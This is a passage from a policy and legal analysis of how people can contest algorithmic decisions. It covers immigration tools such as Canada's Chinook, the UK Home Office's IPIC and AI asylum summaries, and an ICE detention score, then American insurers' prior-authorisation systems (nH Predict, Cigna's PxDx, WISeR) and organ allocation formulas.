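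Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up what applicants are entitled to know about such tools as "not much at all". Justice Battista cautioned that systematically deleting the material may not be best practice, particularly if it includes risk indicators. That caution matters most in cases unlike *Mehrara*. If two officers give the same brief but adequate reasons for refusing the same application, one after reading the file and the other after seeing a flag and choosing a phrase, a court that looks only at the evidence and the reasons will uphold both refusals.

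The Court does not seem to have moved far since. In their July 2026 review, Karas and Asadi describe its approach as cautious and conventional, and *Mehrara* is the latest Chinook ruling they discuss. Winning can also take so long that a student may have lost her university place by then. An officer refused Zahra Akbar Pour Shandiz a study permit on 10 September 2024, and the Federal Court gave judgment on 23 February 2026, more than 17 months later.

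### IPIC and secret recommendations

Canadian applicants at least know that Chinook exists, but the Home Office doesn't tell migrants in Britain when it uses its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool on their records. IPIC selects people who meet certain conditions and recommends what officials should consider doing next. The Home Office told the ICO that this saves staff from searching for the next suitable case.

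Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year making freedom of information requests about the tool. In *Automating the hostile environment*, it reports that the training materials mention recommendations on returns, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit. The tool draws on data about people's health, detention and electronic tags.

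As mentioned earlier, this tool asks officials for reasons only if they disagree with it. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. This is hard to justify, because accepting a recommendation may set someone's removal in motion, so acceptances should have the longer period if either does. These rules give officials a reason to agree, but to find out how often they agree when they shouldn't, the Home Office would have to test them with recommendations known to be wrong.

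In November 2024, the ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of IPIC's rules under an exemption for immigration controls. The department argues that migrants would game the system. That is a fair concern about exact conditions, since some people might, for example, invent a medical problem if they knew the tool passed over anyone who had recently reported one. But it is a poor reason to hide which kinds of decision the tool affects, because nobody could use that information to change a recommendation. In August 2025, the group filed a further complaint with the regulator about the personal data collected and processed by IPIC and a second tool used for electronic monitoring (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*).

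The underlying records can also be wrong. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that staff could no longer correct records themselves after the Home Office introduced Helios, a new border watchlist system, in October 2024. In the first ten days they sent 87 requests to the old corrections team, which could not change anything in the new system. Officers wrongly held some travellers for extra checks. By March 2026, staff had reported more than 6,500 problems through a temporary process, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

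Helios is a different system from IPIC, but a recommendation tool that uses incorrect records will make wrong recommendations, however carefully its designers wrote the rules. A traveller gains little if one officer recognises the mistake and lets her through, because the next officer will see the same record.

### AI summaries in asylum cases

The Home Office has published much more about its asylum interview summaries. In its 2024 pilot, officials who had a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. They were still supposed to read the whole transcript. The summary may have helped them find their way around it, or they may have skimmed. The officials logged the cases themselves, and the evaluation can't show which happened.

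Quality checkers found a similar proportion of sound decisions in both groups. But specialists had already withdrawn the faulty 9% of summaries, so the pilot didn't test what officials do when they receive a faulty one.

Since the national rollout in April 2026, nearly all summaries have gone to officials without a specialist's check. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on ministers' answers and information requests, estimates that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists sampled 203 summaries out of roughly 70,000 cases. Of these, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage failed. Open Rights Group counts those 30 as 15% of the whole sample.

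It isn't clear how the specialists defined a failure, so they may have used a stricter standard than the one used in the pilot. Although they checked only a small fraction of the summaries, 203 is enough for a useful estimate of the error rate if the sample was random. The first-stage failure rate would then probably be between 16% and 28%. But checking a sample doesn't help applicants whose summaries weren't in it. Even at a 15% failure rate, more than 10,000 of the 70,000 summaries would be unfit for use. How many of those led to a wrong decision depends on how many officials went back to the transcript.

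Some of those officials are very new. According to EIN, the borders inspectorate found that asylum decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42.2% a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions. A new asylum official may similarly lack the experience to notice when a summary omits something that usually matters.

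The national figures don't show the promised increase in speed either. Open Rights Group calculates that officials made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month since April than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staff turnover or a change in the kinds of cases could explain this, so the figures don't show that the tool slows officials down.

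The group also commissioned a legal opinion from barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they argue that asylum seekers have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI and to receive the summary. They add that an official who relies on a faulty summary may fail to consider relevant evidence or base the decision on a material mistake of fact, both of which are grounds for judicial review.

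The case for showing applicants the summary is convincing, even though the Home Office can answer that a faulty summary changes nothing because its officials read the evidence. Showing it would cost very little, and a woman who had described a threat to her family would notice within minutes if the summary left it out. It would not reveal any secrets, since the information came from her own interview.

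According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office was still not telling applicants in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the borders inspectorate has asked the group for information while planning next year's inspections. The department told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it will publish updated evaluations.

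### The American detention tool

In the United States, software has also influenced whether migrants stay in detention while their cases continue. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationally in 2013. The program uses facts such as a person's criminal record and family ties to estimate whether they would abscond or endanger the public. At first it could recommend detention or release, or refer the choice to a supervisor. In 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release, though officers could still release people.

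José Velesaca brought the class action *Velesaca v. Decker* after ICE detained him in New York. Until June 2017, the New York office had released about 47% of the people whom an automated tool rated as low risk. Over the next two years or so, it released about 3%. In 2020 a federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein, granted a preliminary injunction. He found that the claimants were likely to prove that the office had a policy of releasing almost nobody, although the law required officers to consider each person's release individually.

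No single file could have shown this, because an officer might have had a good reason to detain one low-risk man, but officers could hardly have had good reasons to detain 97% of them. The figures don't show how much of the change came from the software, because the government had also begun a much tougher detention policy, and managers could have produced the same result without changing the software. Velesaca didn't need to separate the effects of the software and the policy, since either way officers weren't considering people individually.

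In July 2025, ICE took the position that anyone who had entered the country without inspection must generally stay in detention without a bond hearing. Federal courts have disagreed about whether the law supports this. Where ICE's view prevails, a low risk score does little to help these detainees get released.

### Visa revocations

In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas and to revoke their visas. That September, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled in *AAUP v. Rubio* that the government had unlawfully targeted non-citizen students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech. The ruling rested on freedom of speech, so it would apply equally to a list officials compiled by hand. It leaves open how accurate the software has to be and who must check it.

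That spring, ICE staff did a much simpler database search, running about 1.3 million names through a federal crime database and finding roughly 6,400 matches. ICE then terminated thousands of records in the system that tracks foreign students' status, including those of people whose charges prosecutors had dropped. Students sued across the country, and many won temporary orders. In late April the government said it would restore the records while it wrote a new policy.

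ICE treated a match as grounds for termination before anyone had found out what happened in a student's case. Better matching software wouldn't have prevented this, since many of the matches may have been to the right person.

### Automated matches at European borders

EU law forbids that shortcut for air passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passenger records to national units, which automatically compare them with police databases and with preset criteria meant to identify people involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case in June 2022 (C-817/19).

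The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It noted that at least five out of six people the automated checks identified in 2018 and 2019 had been matched wrongly. Staff must therefore review every match individually by non-automated means before passing it on. They need clear criteria and must record each review. The authorities that receive the match must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the automated result.

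Such a review has to be very accurate. At least 500 of the 600 matches would be false. If reviewers dismissed 90% of those and kept all 100 real ones, 50 of the 150 people they passed on would still be innocent.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review, partly because it might be impossible to explain why a passenger had matched the criteria. The authorities needn't reveal the exact criteria while they are handling a case, but if the passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security. This is a better answer to worries about people gaming the criteria than complete secrecy, although a judge who examines the evidence without the passenger may not know which part of it is untrue.

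Human review is also part of ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa. Software will compare each application with security and immigration records, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no match, it will grant the authorisation automatically. Otherwise, staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, will check whether the record concerns the applicant. If they confirm the match, officials in one of the participating countries will process the application manually. These officials can ask for documents or an interview, must assess the risk individually and can't refuse someone automatically because of a risk indicator.

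Applicants who are refused will receive the grounds for the refusal and can appeal, but only in the country that refused them and under its law. A Brazilian planning a week in Tallinn is unlikely to hire an Estonian lawyer, so few people may appeal even if many refusals are wrong. After several postponements, the EU plans to start ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026, with a transitional period of at least six months, so there is no record yet of how well its staff correct false matches.

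### What to request and what a judge can test

Someone challenging a refusal should usually start with their own evidence and the official's reasons, because applicants in Canada won that way. Information about the software can then explain why the reasons don't match the evidence, or reveal a fault that isn't apparent from the reasons.

| Suspected fault | What to request | What a judge can test |
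|---|---|---|
| The official missed key evidence | The summary or extract on her screen, her notes and a log of the documents she opened | Whether the reasons deal with the evidence that pointed the other way |
| She felt bound by a score | The score, her instructions and the office's override figures | Whether she was free to decide otherwise and used that freedom |
| A record was wrong | The applicant's data, with the source and date of each item | Whether the decision rests on a material mistake of fact |
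| Sorting treated a group unfairly | The routing criteria, and refusal rates by route and nationality | Whether the law permits the difference and the evidence justifies it |
| Nobody reviewed an automated match | The reviewer's name, criteria and written conclusion | Whether an individual review took place before the decision |

The deadline for going to court can expire before the department discloses how it made the decision. In England and Wales, a claimant must normally start judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest, but a department can take that long to answer a complex request for personal data. Canada allows only 15 days to challenge a decision made inside the country and 60 days for one made abroad. The claimant's first letter should therefore ask the department to preserve all working notes, scores and summaries, and the claimant shouldn't wait for a full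 reply before filing.

If the department refuses disclosure on security grounds, she can ask for a summary of the case against her and invite the judge to examine the rest privately, where the court's rules allow it. Figures on how the office treats other people are harder for one applicant to obtain, but groups such as JCWI may already have them.

If an applicant wins her challenge and the case is sent back to the same department, she should ask for a different official to decide it. She should also ask the department to correct any errors in the record first and to avoid showing the new official the old score or summary.

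## Contesting algorithmic decisions in medicine

Someone refused a visa receives a decision she can challenge. But if a radiologist and his software both miss a woman's cancer, she gets a letter saying her scan was clear, so she has nothing to appeal and may not discover the mistake for a year.

Insurers also use software to help decide which treatments to pay for, and transplant services use it to rank people waiting for an organ. The ways of contesting these decisions differ a good deal:

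| Decision | Main ways to contest it | What the patient can get |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician's diagnosis | Second opinion, complaint or negligence claim | A new diagnosis, an investigation or compensation |
| An insurer's refusal to pay | Internal review, then appeal | The treatment or the money |
| A patient's rank for an organ | A request for an exception from the transplant team | A higher place on the list |

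### When a doctor uses the software

A second opinion is the quickest way to correct a wrong diagnosis, because it can come while treatment would still help. It works best if the second doctor reads the original scan before seeing the first report or the software's marks, since radiologists often follow wrong suggestions. A second hospital that uses the same software may repeat the mistake.

A complaint to the hospital or the medical regulator can lead to an apology or an investigation, but not usually to compensation. It may still help other patients, because if the hospital finds a fault in the software and tells the medical device regulator, that regulator can warn every other hospital that uses the software.

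To get compensation, the patient usually has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent professional and that this caused her harm. Causation can be harder to prove than the mistake. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's error delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his estimated chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived even with prompt treatment. Some American states do compensate people for a lost chance.

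The doctor remains responsible whether she follows the software or rejects it. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, examines that liability under American law. A doctor who gives the accepted standard of care is generally not liable, even if she rejected better advice from the software. If she follows unusual advice and it harms the patient, she may be liable. Doctors therefore have a reason to use software mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. This protects patients from bad advice but also keeps them from benefiting when the software recommends something better.

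Jurors may judge doctors differently depending on what an AI system found. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient if the radiologist had worked without AI, 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 73% if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. That last share fell to 49% when participants also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false.

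A radiologist who expects jurors to blame her for overriding an alarm has a reason to accept alarms she doubts, and healthy patients will have unnecessary tests as a result. A hospital that measures how often its software raises false alarms can use that rate to defend a radiologist who sensibly overrides an alarm.

The patient may also be able to sue the hospital or the software's manufacturer. The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. For any of these claims, she needs to know what the software showed, so she should ask for its output and version number along with her medical records.

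### Prior authorisation and the five levels of appeal

Patients have much clearer rights when an insurer refuses to pay. Many American insurers require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. The doctor sends a request with the patient's records. The insurer checks the request against its coverage criteria and approves it, approves part of it or denies it.

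The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, reports that 99% of members need prior authorisation for some services. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Since January 2026 they have had seven days to answer a standard request, down from 14.

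A member who receives a denial can go through up to five levels:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconsideration | The insurer, using someone who didn't make the first decision |
| 2. Independent review | An outside organisation under contract to Medicare |
| 3. Hearing | An administrative law judge, if about $200 or more is at stake |
| 4. Council review | The Medicare Appeals Council |
| 5. Court | A federal district court, if about $2,000 or more is at stake |

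The first level of a Medicare appeal is an internal review by the insurer. If the insurer upholds its denial, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. This rule is valuable because it spares a sick person from filing a second challenge. The patient must request each later level herself.

A faster procedure applies when an insurer is about to stop paying for a stay in a nursing home. The insurer must give at least two days' notice, and the patient has until noon on the day before payment ends to ask an independent organisation for a review. If she stays and loses the review, she has to pay for the extra days. If she wins, the insurer can send a new notice soon afterwards, and she has to request another review.

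Most people with other private health insurance also start with an internal review. They can then take a dispute about medical judgement to an outside reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer.

### What an overturn rate proves

According to KFF, members or their doctors challenged 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. People are more likely to appeal if they have a good case, so this rate is not a reliable estimate of the share of all denials that are wrong.

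Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed. Suppose that every appeal reaches the correct result. Successful appeals then prove that a share *a* × *s* of all denials was wrong, but we know nothing about the share 1 − *a* that nobody appealed. If all of those were right, the total share of wrong denials is

*a* × *s* = 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 9.3%

If all of them were wrong, it is

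*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) ≈ 9.3% + 88.5% = 97.8%

The 80.7% overturn rate shows only that between 9.3% and 97.8% of denials were wrong, or about 380,000 to 4 million requests. The gap between these limits always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed.

Overturn rates are nearly useless for comparing insurers. KFF reports that Kaiser reversed 51.0% of the denials its members appealed, the lowest rate of any insurer, while Centene reversed 95.5%. But Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of their denials, so anywhere from 0.8% to 99.2% of all its denials could have been wrong.

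To narrow the range, someone has to check the denials that nobody appealed. If a share *q* of them is wrong, the share of all denials that are wrong is *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *q*. With the 2024 figures, that is 18% if *q* is 10%, and 54% if *q* is 50%.

The US health department's Office of Inspector General came close to such a check in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care* (2022). Its reviewers examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That share is much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top, but at the number of denials issued in 2024 it would still mean more than 500,000 wrongful refusals a year.

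The two figures measure slightly different things. The inspector general's reviewers considered whether a request met the rules, while an appeal can also succeed, as KFF acknowledges, because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. An insurer might also give in because a dispute costs more than the treatment. In either case the reversal doesn't prove that the original denial was wrong, so 9.3% may be too high even as a lower limit.

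### nH Predict

UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, faces a proposed class action over its use of nH Predict. This tool compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how much care she will need, including how long she will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital.

The case takes its name from Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent about $150,000 over the following year. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and pressured staff to keep to the tool's estimates. No court has decided whether these claims are true.

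The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because about 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. According to the same complaint, about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If the same share of denials is appealed, anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of all denials could have been wrong, so the overturn rate is almost no help in estimating how often the tool errs.

A UnitedHealth spokesman said in 2023 that nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations" but helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes how its subsidiary naviHealth divides the work. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about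 122 physicians, who review each patient's clinical information and decide.

That would be a substantial safeguard, but the tool could still influence the result by affecting which cases reach a physician. If coordinators referred everyone who stayed past the estimated date, a patient with an estimate of 14 days would risk a denial on day 15, while one with the same condition and an estimate of 25 days would not. The lawsuit may reveal whether naviHealth worked this way.

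In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs continue with two claims based on their contracts. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about insurance claims, so the remaining dispute is whether it kept that promise. This is a narrow basis for protecting patients, since an insurer could reword its documents.

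The plaintiffs have since won access to much of the evidence. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid care coordinators, and of what its internal AI Review Board did. It may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code. The plaintiffs can therefore investigate how staff used nH Predict, but will find it much harder to test whether its estimates were accurate.

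The order also mentions a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the tool caused it or that the extra denials were wrong. The company may have tightened its policies at the same time.

A trial is still some way off. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August 2026, UnitedHealth tried to add the defence that courts can't award damages that would in effect change regulator-approved rates. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken objects in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for doing so had passed more than a year earlier. Humana, which faces a very similar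 lawsuit in Kentucky, points out in *Defendant's Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that the Minnesota ruling doesn't bind the court there.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

In UnitedHealth's case, the parties dispute what the physicians did. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) process raises the question of whether a doctor who signs a batch of denials has decided anything. It checks the treatment on a bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay.

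In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. Internal documents showed that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If that is right, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the resulting lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company has also said that the process applies after treatment and so never stops anyone from receiving care, though a patient can still get an unexpected bill.

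Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the company argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated its PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's wording rules out a process in which an algorithm decides and the medical director only "pushes the button".

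He also allowed a claim under a California law that lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations, including the 1.2-second figure, were true. Courthouse News notes that such a ruling doesn't decide the merits.

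Drozd's one finding of fact went against the plaintiffs. He found that PxDx hadn't reviewed the claims of three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose name is on the case. A Cigna doctor had testified in writing that the company sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx. Cigna had sent no such letter to these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned what Cigna was doing only from the 2023 article. The judge dismissed two of his claims as too late, partly because the letter had named the system. A notice that names the software without explaining it may therefore harm a patient more than it helps.

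The judge also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that covered the treatment, but he allowed them to amend it. The rest of the case mainly challenges how Cigna reviews insurance claims. If the plaintiffs win, a court could order the company to change that process for everyone, but the order wouldn't by itself pay for anyone's treatment.

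By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that, between October 2026 and March 2027, the two sides argue over whether the case can be a class action. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Rules on medical necessity

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to apply the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare. Insurers must decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer denies a request on medical grounds, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review it.

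The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied this rule to software in guidance issued in February 2024. Its example closely resembles the allegations against UnitedHealth. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but it can't stop paying just because the predicted date has arrived. It must first check the patient's current condition. CMS proposed further rules on AI later that year, but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

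States have gone further. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, amended the law at issue in the Cigna case. It says that software can't deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and it requires insurers' tools to consider the individual patient and not only data about groups. Several states have since passed laws of their own, and the wording matters a great deal:

| State | Main rule on denials |
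|---|---|
| California | A licensed professional, not software, must decide medical necessity |
| Texas | An automated system can't make a denial, even in part |
| Nebraska | AI can't be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each denial and use independent judgement |

Nebraska's rule has the same weakness as the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, because an insurer can comply by adding a signature. Arizona's rule deals with the signature directly, but a patient would still struggle to prove that a medical director hadn't used his own judgement. None of the four laws makes insurers test whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

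Many patients fall outside these laws. Federal law generally stops states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans. It also exempts employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, and most Americans with employer health coverage have this arrangement. State law can still protect people whose employers buy insurance. In the Cigna ruling, Drozd held that federal law on employee benefits didn't override California's rule, because the rule regulates insurance.

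### WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has long required prior authorisation for only a few services. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial of wider prior authorisation, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. One company in each of six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington) uses AI and other technology to review requests. The trial covers skin substitutes for wounds, nerve stimulator implants and some knee surgery, among other services. According to RISE's *New report*, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services left out services for which a long delay would put patients at substantial risk.

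CMS says that a licensed clinician, not a machine, must make any decision to refuse a request for prior authorization. The doctor can resubmit a refused request with more evidence but can't appeal the refusal. An appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment, submitted a claim and had Medicare deny it, and few doctors or patients will take that risk with an expensive implant.

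The contractors' pay is more controversial. They receive a percentage of the savings their reviews produce (DLA Piper, 2026). Doctors can skip prior authorisation, but a contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* says the contractor may earn a payment for each such review that ends in a denial.

CMS believes the way it pays contractors gives them no reason to deny requests improperly, because it monitors their denials and can cut their pay or remove them. It also adjusts their pay for quality. These controls work only if CMS finds the wrongful denials. It can't rely on appeals for this, since people appealed only 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare in 2022. A flat fee for each review would avoid the problem, although it might encourage contractors to hurry.

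The first results are patchy. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that reached them, which suggests that they did more than confirm the first result. More than a fifth of all requests had to wait for a physician's approval.

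The remaining 16% is about twice the denial rate in Medicare Advantage and well below the 22.9% for traditional Medicare's existing prior authorisation programmes in 2024. The services differ too much for either comparison to show whether the refusals were right.

Hospitals have told Congress that patients are waiting longer for care, according to BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* (2026). Hospitals have a stake in the outcome because WISeR can reduce their income, but CMS could settle the matter by publishing its own figures. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked for these figures, including waiting times and appeal rates in each state.

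Some doctors no longer face these delays. In June, CMS exempted those who had secured approval for at least 80% of their requests, according to *WISeR Model* (2026), a page by Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington. Savings will probably be modest in the first year, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, because most of the spending is on skin substitutes, and rising prices explain much of its growth. Georgetown CHIR reports that a determination by Congress's auditor has opened the way for Congress to repeal the programme.

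### Scarce organs

An insurer could approve every deserving request, but a transplant service doesn't have enough organs for every patient who needs one, so when doctors move one patient up the list, others move down. This makes organ allocation a good test of whether exceptions correct a formula or distort it.

Since 2018, a Transplant Benefit Score has ranked most adults waiting for a liver in Britain. When a liver becomes available, the formula estimates how much longer each patient would live with it than without, but counts only the next five years. Suppose a woman of 30 would live three years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a man of 62 would live one year without it and six with it. She would gain 27 years and he would gain five, but under the five-year limit she scores two and he scores four, so he gets the liver.

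In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argue that the limit on how far ahead the score predicts survival puts young people at a serious disadvantage. The limit has some justification, because predictions become less reliable further ahead, and the score does favour people who will die soon without a transplant. Patients can't appeal against their scores, and an appeal would be a poor remedy anyway, because the fault, if it is one, affects every young patient on the list.

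The United States makes much more use of exceptions. Its MELD score uses blood tests to estimate how soon someone will die of liver failure. It works badly for people with liver cancer, whose blood tests may look fairly normal while the tumour grows too large for a transplant to help. Their doctors can therefore get them a higher score than the formula gives.

MELD exceptions corrected an omission, but at first they gave too many points. Patients with liver cancer received extra points every three months, whether or not they had become sicker. *MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes* (Massie et al., 2011) found that people with exceptions were more likely to get a transplant and less likely to die waiting than people without them. Regional boards also differed in how readily they approved unusual requests.

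In May 2019, a National Liver Review Board replaced the regional boards. Its reviewers come from across the country and follow written guidance. Most exceptions now give the patient a fixed score, set slightly below the typical score of people who receive transplants in the area. Reformers could make this change because the system had recorded every exception and what happened to the patient. An insurer or welfare agency that lets staff override a formula should likewise record each override and its outcome.

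Exceptions did little for women, who were more likely than men to die waiting for a liver. MELD relies partly on creatinine, a waste product whose level depends on muscle mass, so it tended to underestimate how ill women were. No single patient's file would have revealed this. In 2023, the transplant network changed the formula to give women extra points.

The network went further with kidneys. Until 2022, many hospitals used a formula that overestimated Black patients' kidney function, which delayed their entry to the waiting list. The network banned the formula and ordered hospitals to find everyone it had affected and correct their waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had received credit for an average of about two more years of waiting, without having to appeal.
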